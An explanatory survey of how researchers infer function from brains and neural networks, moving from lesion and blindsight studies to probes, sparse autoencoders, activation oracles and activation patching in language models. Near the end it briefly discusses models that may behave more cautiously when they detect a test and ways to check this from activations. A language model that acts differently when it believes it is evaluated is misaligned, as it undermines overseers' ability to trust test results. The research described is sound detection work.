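In 2011 the *New York Times* published an article claiming that people love their iPhones, on the evidence that seeing and hearing the phones activated the insular cortex. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists signed a letter objecting to this. They noted that as many as a third of imaging studies find activity in the insula, and that studies of decision making link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones. If the probability of insula activity is one third, Bayes' rule implies that observing it can at most triple the probability of any mental process. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that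 people were feeling love should raise that to no more than 15%.

The same data have better uses. Poldrack (2008) recommends treating a reverse inference as a hypothesis to test in the next experiment. Henson (2006) describes a "forward inference", in which the experimenter starts with two theories that disagree about whether two tasks use the same processes. Qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain during the two tasks favour the theory that the processes differ. The experimenter does not need to know what any one region does.

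### Damage and the case of D.F.

None of these recordings shows that a person needs the active region. Brain damage can provide that evidence. In one of the best-known cases, carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 damaged the brain of a woman called D.F. She could see colours and textures but could not recognise objects by their shape.

Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues tested her in 1991 with a slot that they could turn to any angle. When they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, her answers were close to random, but when they asked her to post the card through it, she turned the card correctly as she reached, almost as well as healthy people did. She also opened her fingers to suit the width of a block when reaching for it, though she could not show its width with her finger and thumb. Like the people who misjudged a hill's steepness in words but matched it accurately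 by hand, she could guide her movements with visual information that was missing from her judgments.

One patient is weak evidence for separate processes. Matching an angle may be harder than posting a card, in which case damage to a single system could impair only the harder task. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes the argument much stronger. In 1994 Goodale and colleagues compared D.F. with R.V., who had damage higher up and further back in the brain. R.V. could tell irregular shapes apart but placed her fingers badly when she picked them up, while D.F. showed the reverse. A difference in difficulty alone would not explain this, because the same task should have been harder for both women.

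This pattern, a double dissociation between patients, is good evidence that the two tasks depend on different things, though not necessarily on separate modules. David Plaut showed in 1995 that damage to different parts of a single artificial network could produce a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract ones.

The tasks may also differ in ways the experimenter did not intend. In 2012 Thomas Schenk pointed out that D.F. touched the block every time she grasped it, so she could learn from her errors, but got no such feedback when she judged its width. When he had her reach for a block she could see but not touch, her grip no longer matched its size. Robert Whitwell and colleagues replied in 2014 that her grip still matched the size of the block she saw if she touched some object at the end of the reach, even when that object was always the same size and so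 she could not use it to correct her errors. This answers the simplest version of Schenk's objection, but her ability still seems more fragile than the early reports suggested.

### Blindsight

Unlike D.F., who knew that she could see, people who lose the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain say that they see nothing in the opposite half of their visual field. Yet some of them can answer questions about what is there if an experimenter makes them guess. This ability is called blindsight.

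*Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes the main cases. A patient known as GY lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at the age of eight, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. He said he did not see bright spots flashed in most of his right visual field, but he could tell which way a stimulus there was moving, in some conditions with almost 100% accuracy. An earlier patient, DB, reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field, but he could tell an X from an O there and distinguish lines at different angles.

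These results are good evidence that such judgments do not require an intact primary visual cortex, provided no islands of it survived. Most researchers also conclude that the judgments do not require awareness. Phillips disagrees because he thinks the patients have conscious vision that is very poor and unlike ordinary sight, and that they are cautious about calling it seeing.

Signal detection theory shows how a patient could rarely report seeing a stimulus and still detect it well in a forced choice. Suppose that a stimulus raises his internal evidence by two standard deviations, and that he says "I saw something" only if the evidence is four standard deviations above its average when nothing is there. He will then report about 2% of the stimuli. If the experimenter instead shows a stimulus in one of two intervals and asks which, the patient can choose the interval with the stronger evidence,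 and he will be right about 92% of the time. The same evidence produces both results, so the gap between them does not show that any of the evidence was unconscious.

Some findings fit this account well. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) first reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient, GR. They then replaced the yes-or-no question about awareness with a graded scale. Her accuracy rose and fell with her awareness ratings, and they concluded that she had degraded conscious vision.

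Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), reply with an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness of 43% of the stimuli on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side, so general caution probably doesn't explain the difference. But his bets there were a worse guide to which answers were correct. He seems to have known that he did well overall without being able to tell on which trials.

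Phillips can answer that GY used a different standard on each side because the experiences were so different. Michel and Lau think this unlikely, since healthy people find it hard to apply different standards to different places. They also cite an experiment by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey. In theory, sensitivity in a two-interval task should be √2 times sensitivity in a yes-or-no task. This held for GY's good side and for moving stimuli on his blind side, but his yes-or-no answers about still stimuli on the blind side were worse than predicted. Phillips attributes this to a standard that shifted from trial to trial. Michel and Lau accept that it may have shifted, but suggest this was because GY had no experience of the stimuli to anchor it.

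Phillips and Michel and Lau disagree about what the standard is. Phillips treats it as a rule for reporting, so evidence below it can still be conscious. Michel and Lau suggest that the visual system may have its own threshold, which a signal must cross before there is any experience. A patient's answers alone cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. The matched comparison makes it hard to deny that GY's reports of awareness lagged far behind his accuracy. It doesn't show that he had no experience, and Michel and Lau do not base their argument on that.

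### Stimulation and effects that spread

Damage is rarely confined to one region, and the brain may reorganise in the years before anyone tests the patient. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) avoids some of these problems. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which disturbs the brain tissue beneath the coil for a fraction of a second. The experimenter can compare the same person with and without the disturbance.

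In 2009 David Pitcher and colleagues applied TMS to three neighbouring regions of visual cortex while people judged whether two pictures were the same. Stimulating the occipital face area made people worse at matching faces but not bodies or objects. Stimulating the extrastriate body area impaired only judgments of bodies, and stimulating the lateral occipital area, part of the region damaged in D.F., impaired only judgments of objects. Noise or discomfort from the coil is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would have to affect a different category at each site.

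Silencing a brain region can also contradict what recordings from it suggest. When monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, activity in a parietal region called LIP builds up much like the total in the diffusion model and predicts their choices. But when Leor Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced LIP with a drug, the monkeys' accuracy hardly changed, so they did not seem to need the information LIP carried about the decision. Silencing a visual area called MT, whose activity predicted the choices less well, made them much less accurate. When Danique Jeurissen and colleagues repeated the LIP test in 2022, silencing the region did disturb choices at first, but the monkeys then compensated. A lack of effect may therefore only mean that another region has taken over.

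A positive result is ambiguous too because, as *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* notes, local disturbances affect the whole network, including distant sites with no direct connection to the disturbed one. This effect is known as diaschisis. Christian Ruff and colleagues observed it in 2006 by applying TMS inside an fMRI scanner. Pulses to a frontal region that helps control eye movements changed activity in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, and how strong a pattern's contrast looked. Without the scanner, an experimenter might have concluded that the frontal region itself represents contrast.

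To limit this problem, experimenters stimulate a second site, give people a second task, or record from other regions at the same time. Even then, the safest conclusion is that performance depends on activity that the stimulation altered.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Nobody has a complete account of the brain to check such conclusions against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried common neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a fully understood chip used in early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated these three video games as the chip's behaviour. They could record or alter any transistor.

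First they damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damaging any of another 1,565 stopped none. A further 200 stopped two games, and the remaining 186 stopped only one. Each of these 186 helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game needed at that point and the others did not. A researcher who had only the damage results might wrongly conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors", specialised for that game.

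They then analysed the chip's wiring and activity:

| Analysis | What it showed | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Relating single transistors to the picture | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The ones examined had no direct part in setting brightness |
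| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that differed between regions, as in a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some true influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, two parts of the chip that store numbers | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Some components followed the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing | How the chip uses these signals to carry out instructions |

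Engineers describe the chip as repeating a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with circuits such as adders, and stores the result. None of the analyses revealed this cycle, even though the researchers had a perfect wiring diagram and unlimited recordings.

Critics doubted that much about brains can be learned from a failure on a chip. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Gaël Varoquaux, in a remark quoted on Slashdot, said that the 6502 was about as different from a brain as it could be. One difference is that brains usually tolerate the loss of single neurons, whereas damage to a single transistor stopped every game in about 44% of cases. Jonas and Kording accept that the two are very different, but argue that many of the differences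 should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, behaves the same way every time, and has parts that are all alike. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, largely agreed with them.

A more specific answer is that Jonas and Kording ran poor experiments. A neuroscientist studying vision would choose tasks that differ in one respect, as Pitcher and colleagues did, rather than show participants three films and damage their brains at random. Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They say that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition, but that finding a task that uses only one aspect of the brain is very hard.

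Damaging one part at a time can also mislead. If either of two parts can do a job, removing just one has no effect, so each looks useless until both are removed. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* tested this on a small network trained to play an arcade game. Removing single units gave a biased picture of what each contributed, and removing many combinations of units revealed contributions that the single removals had missed. But the number of combinations doubles with each added part, so investigators can test only a sample of them in anything as large as a brain.

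Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. Jonas and Kording wanted the analyses to lead towards an engineer's description, with its registers and adders. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) instead proposes a practical test, in which investigators show that they understand a circuit by finding the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a new, specified way. Replacing the whole circuit would not count, because that requires no knowledge of how the original worked. Finding the "Donkey Kong transistors" would fall well short of this standard, because knowing which parts stop a game when they break is not enough to work out how to change the game's rules.

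## Reading information from a neural network's activations

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, as Jonas and Kording could record every transistor, and they have the same difficulty interpreting the recordings. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which is the method Soon and colleagues used to predict button presses from brain scans, applied to an artificial network.

### Training a linear probe

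A researcher who wants to know whether a model's activations carry information about the tone of a film review would do the following:

1. Label the property. She collects 1,000 reviews, half of them favourable and half hostile.
2. Collect the activations. She runs each review through the model and saves the residual stream at one layer and one position, such as the last token. Each review is now a vector of perhaps 4,000 numbers.
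3. Fit the classifier. She uses 800 reviews to fit a linear classifier that separates the favourable ones from the hostile ones.
4. Test it on the other 200. Near-copies of a review must all go on the same side of the split, or the probe can succeed by recognising a text it has already seen.
5. Repeat at other layers. If she reports only the best layer, she should measure its accuracy on reviews that played no part in choosing it.

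If the probe is right 90% of the time, the tone can be decoded from that layer, but the model may not have computed it. Many hostile reviews contain the word "awful", and a classifier could recognize them from that word alone. Researchers use several baselines to rule out such explanations.

| Baseline | Procedure | What a high score on it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels to the inputs at random and train the probe again | The accuracy comes from something other than the property, such as unequal numbers of the two labels or an error in the test |
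| Input embeddings | Train the probe on the word vectors that enter the first layer | The words alone reveal the property, so the layers need not have worked it out |
| Untrained network | Train the probe on a network of the same design with random weights | The design passes the information along without any learning |
| Control task | Train the probe on arbitrary labels that it can learn only by memorising | The probe may have learned the task by itself |

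Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which studied how ELMo, an early language model, represents parts of speech. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these assignments, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined "selectivity" as the probe's accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

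| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify from that layer's activations.

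*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of these control tasks, pointing out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task. Pure memorising is therefore the best strategy for the control task but a poor one for the real task. Selectivity can help a researcher spot a probe that is too powerful, but it does not measure how much of the probe's score came from memorising.

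A control is more useful if it accounts for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states, taken from different points in a model's written reasoning, would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control.

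### Locating an altered sentence

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe could read from a model with what the model could report. The study used OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model whose developers have published weights from every stage of training.

In each trial, the model reads nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." The researchers add a vector to the residual stream at every word of one sentence, which changes the model's processing but not the text. Half of the vectors stand for a concept, such as volcanoes, and half point in random directions. The researchers then ask the model which sentence the change affected, and count the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest probability as its answer. The probe uses the residual stream at the last token before the answer to predict which sentence was affected.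 Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

The researchers made nine versions of each passage, altering the activations for a different sentence in each. The text was identical across versions, so a probe on the input embeddings could do no better than chance. They kept all nine versions on the same side of the train-test split. In the main experiment, they made the change just after the first layer (layer 0), with a vector four times as long as a typical activation there, and the probe read layer 24.

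| Stage of training | Layer of the change | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

After 8.4 billion tokens, less than 1% of its training, the model's activations contained almost perfect information about the location, but its answers contained none. The comparison was uneven, because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials while the model was given no examples. After so little training, the model also may not have been able to answer any question of this form. The result therefore does not show that something blocked the information from reaching the model's answers.

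By the end of training, the model's answers had improved by more than 78 percentage points, while the probe's had improved by less than one. The model seems to have learned to report information that was already in its activations. Training might also have made the trace of the change clearer, but the probe started at 98.3% and had little room to register an improvement. The similar final scores do not show that the model and the probe rely on the same features. To find out, researchers would have to alter the features the probe uses and see whether the model's answers change.

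The probe also reached 37.2% accuracy on the network before any training, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. Even with random weights, attention mixes some of each earlier position into later ones, so a large added vector affects later activations. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in three other networks with random weights and no question in the prompt. Using a vector eight times the typical length, the probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, against about 11% when there was no change to find. Being able to decode the location is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to monitor itself. Training made the location much easier to decode, though the same relative change may disrupt trained and untrained networks by different amounts.

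The results for layer 6 show how much the outcome depends on the set-up. A researcher who had tried only that layer might have concluded that the model usually cannot locate a change. The 89.6% may overstate how well the model does in general, because the researchers chose layer 0 after a wider search, as the setting where the released model answered best.

When the researchers ran the no-question experiment on the trained model, a probe scored 14.3%, which was above chance, with no change at all. They could not explain this, so they drew no conclusion about how training affects the spread of the signal. In the random networks, probes scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered sentences, but 11.1% to 12.2% when the researchers removed the numbering. A test on held-out inputs in the same format can therefore overstate how well a probe generalizes.

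### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that produces a list of candidate features without labels. It relies on the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder approximates an activation x as a sum of such directions:

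x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, z₁ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most z values to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a small Google model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

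The features have no names at first. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. To test the label, they give it to a second language model, which predicts which of 100 new passages will activate the feature. Half of the passages do, so random guessing would score about 50%.

This test can give a high score to a label that is too broad. If the other 50 passages are chosen at random, few will mention any bridge, so "bridges" could score about as well as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature labeled "the Golden Gate Bridge", and when researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about that bridge. But according to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), other bridges can activate the feature too.

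The features an autoencoder finds may also not be the ones the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. Yet three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

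Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions did almost as well on the usual tests. Their labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and they worked about as well for editing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

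These near-matches are less damaging than they sound because the restriction was loose. A direction that started at right angles to a true feature could still turn about 37 degrees towards it, which is enough to learn a good deal. With the directions completely fixed, one design accounted for only 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another was clearly worse at editing facts. However, fully random directions worked as well as learned ones for finding a single feature that predicts a given concept (accuracy was 0.70 for both), because some of the tens of thousands of directions will match a concept by luck.

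The list of features also changes when researchers repeat the training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of features reappear when the same autoencoder is retrained from different random starting values. It also cites evidence that an ordinary linear probe predicts a known property better than a probe built on autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders therefore seem most useful for suggesting properties nobody had thought to look for, which researchers can then test in other ways.

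### Asking a decoder what activations contain

In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which a language model takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. To use it, a researcher saves activations from the original model and writes a prompt that contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. At each placeholder, the program adds the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length:

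new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then writes its answer. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions in the original model's prompt, some required a yes-or-no judgment about a text, and others required the words before or after the activations.

One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The word was not in the text, and always guessing the same one of the 20 words would have been right about 5% of the time. The oracle must therefore have read something from the activations, though most of its answers were wrong.

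Several successors appeared in 2026. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes using activations from several layers and positions at once, and the oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reads every layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) describes a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from that description alone. Both copies first learn from summaries of texts, and training then rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

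Anthropic used this method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

### Telling a reading from a guess

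A decoder is a fluent language model, so it can give a plausible answer even when the activation contributes little. It may also reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer from that text. For example, a decoder might recover the words "I want my money back" and infer from them that the user is angry, whether or not the original model represented anger. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the text did as well as or better than decoders given the activations.

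A researcher can check for this in several ways:

- Give the same question and the original text to a language model without the activations. The decoder has to do better than this to show that it found anything more.
- Ask about something that is not in the text, such as the secret word.
- Swap in an activation from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not come from the activation.
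- Reverse the options. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeated the question with the order reversed, because a decoder may favour the option it read last.
- Ask several times. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that an oracle's answers carry no sign of how certain they are, and describes a method that keeps only answers on which repeated samples agree. This removes unstable guesses but not a consistent bias.
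- Change the activation to match a different answer and see whether the model's behaviour follows. While Claude was writing a couplet, a description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the edit into a change in the activation, and got a different rhyme about half the time.

These checks apply to what a decoder reports. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept may still be present in the activations when the decoder doesn't mention it.

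Another weakness of descriptions trained by reconstruction is that they can include false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The wrong name could still help the second copy reconstruct the activation, because it conveys the right dynasty. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions were good enough to distinguish a true account of an activation from an account of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one to four false claims, the true account was chosen only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

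*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims does not fall with more training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the rate by changing the method, but found that long training can make the descriptions worse at some of the tasks investigators need them for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for general themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims are more often true.

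### From an active concept to a belief or a goal

Most of these methods are better at finding concepts than at finding a system's beliefs and desires, which Chalmers argues are what people usually need to know. A model in which the concepts of killing and humans are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a complete proposition is not enough, because the system might believe it, want it to be true, or only be supposing it. Chalmers calls these states propositional attitudes. He uses the term broadly enough that even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, which lets him avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds.

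Many theories of what an internal state represents appeal to the information it carries (what it correlates with) or to its use (what it leads the system to do). Probes mainly provide evidence of information, and interventions evidence of use. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found both kinds of evidence in a network they had trained to play the board game Othello. Using a probe, they could tell from the network's activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations to indicate the other colour, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers regards this as a much stronger case for a belief-like state than the probe's accuracy alone.

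Goals are harder to establish. Training a probe for them would require examples labelled with the system's goals, which are what the researcher is trying to discover. Geiping (2026) similarly argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that there is no objective signal for checking probes of whether a model regards an action as good or bad. Chalmers suggests a test based on action, under which a system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

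A program that screens loan applications might have activations that represent the proposition that applicants from a certain district are refused. If this is a belief, the program should use it to predict past decisions and revise it after seeing records of approvals. If it is a goal, the program should choose actions that lead to refusals. The most informative test would be to change which actions lead to refusals, for example by swapping the meanings of the "approve" and "refuse" boxes on the form. A program with the goal should switch boxes once it has learned of the change, whereas one that merely associates the district with a particular box might not.

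Claims that a model believes it is being tested need the same kind of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions mentioned testing more often for transcripts of tests than for real conversations, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. They accept that they cannot check this against the model's beliefs. We would expect the same pattern whether the model believed it was being tested or its activations only registered that the text looked like a test. If the model behaves more cautiously in tests, a researcher could suppress the internal state without changing the text. If the caution then disappeared but the model could still describe the text as a test, the state would be acting like a belief about the model's own situation.

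## Tracing a network's computation by changing its activations

A probe can read information that the network never uses. Suppose a residual stream held only two numbers, and every later layer depended only on the first. If an earlier layer encoded the tone of a film review in the second, a probe could read the tone perfectly, but changing that number would not affect the output. In a real model, with thousands of numbers and dozens of layers, nobody can tell by inspection what the later layers depend on. Researchers therefore change an activation, let the model finish its run and check whether the output changes.

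### Copying an activation from one run into another

The most controlled way to do this is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with two prompts, a "clean" one that should produce "Paris" and a "corrupted" one that should produce "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
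2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the value saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

The usual measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then

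share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the patch has restored 6/8 of the difference, a score of 0.75. The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. For example, it is negative if a patch pushes the model even further towards "Rome". The scores for different components need not add up to 1, because if one component passes its result to another, patching either of them may restore the whole difference.

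Patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that researchers can therefore choose what to look for by choosing the prompts. Comparing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre finds components that process the landmark, while comparing an English prompt with an Italian one finds components that represent the language. Neither comparison would find a component that represents only that the sentence is about a location.

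Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs the original value to keep the answer. The table shows which single patches have an effect when a component C takes its input from A and B.

| What C needs | Patches that restore the right answer | Patches that break it |
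|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | C | A, B or C |
| Either A or B | A, B or C | C |

A researcher who copies in only one direction can therefore miss two of the three components.

A patch that completely restores the answer may still make a component seem more important than it is. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron there combines the two words. Patching only the neuron restores "Prize", because its saved value already includes the information the head carried.

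### Removing an activation or adding to it

Ablation removes an activation without copying one from a chosen prompt. Researchers either set it to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. They can also add a direction to the residual stream:

new x = x + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. When v stands for a chosen concept, this is concept injection.

| Intervention | Question it answers | Main weakness |
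|---|---|---|
| Patching | Does this activation carry the difference between the two prompts? | It misses anything the prompts share |
| Zero ablation | Does the output depend on this activation being present? | The activation may never be zero in ordinary use |
| Mean ablation | Does the output depend on how this activation varies? | The result depends on which prompts went into the average |
| Adding a direction | Can this direction push the output in a particular way? | The model may not normally use it |

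The choice of intervention can reverse a conclusion about what neurons do. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied between questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, which the comparison with random neurons would not have revealed. There was no evidence that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

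Adding a direction can be persuasive evidence when it produces a specific change. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. But the answer changed only when they made the synonym features about four times as active as in the original prompt. The experiment therefore shows that later layers can respond to those features in all three languages, but it is weaker evidence of what the features do at ordinary strength.

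### Building a graph of the computation

Patching can locate an important MLP, but an MLP does many unrelated jobs, so locating it explains little about the algorithm. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to break the computation into smaller steps. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. A transcoder learns to map an MLP's input to its output, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs an activation.

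Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. At layer 3, for example,

MLP output ≈ D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁ lists the activities of the features that read layer 1, and D₁₃ contains the directions they add at layer 3. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

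Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. The best one for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original could easily predict.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term to each MLP output, equal to the part the features failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns and some rescaling factors at their values in the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms would guarantee this match even if the features were meaningless, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

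The corrections also make the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If feature s has activity aₛ, its link to feature t has the strength

link from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where wₛₜ is a fixed weight for that prompt. The links into t, including those from error terms and input words, add up to its total input, apart from any constant. The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through the active features to the possible next tokens. The error terms have links going out but none coming in, so a researcher who follows a path back to one can go no further.

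Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes (features, words and error terms) and links that most influence the output. The reduced graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour, but it may still have tens of thousands of links. They then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

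The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. They usually reverse the activity of a group of features, multiplying it by −1 or a more negative number, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would at a layer chosen in advance.

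In a more systematic test on the 18-layer model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were fairly accurate one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition suits this method because researchers can test a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds whenever the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, for instance, produces a regular grid of points. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths:

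| Stage | Estimating the size | Fixing the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One is around 30 and the other around 59 | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Combining them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

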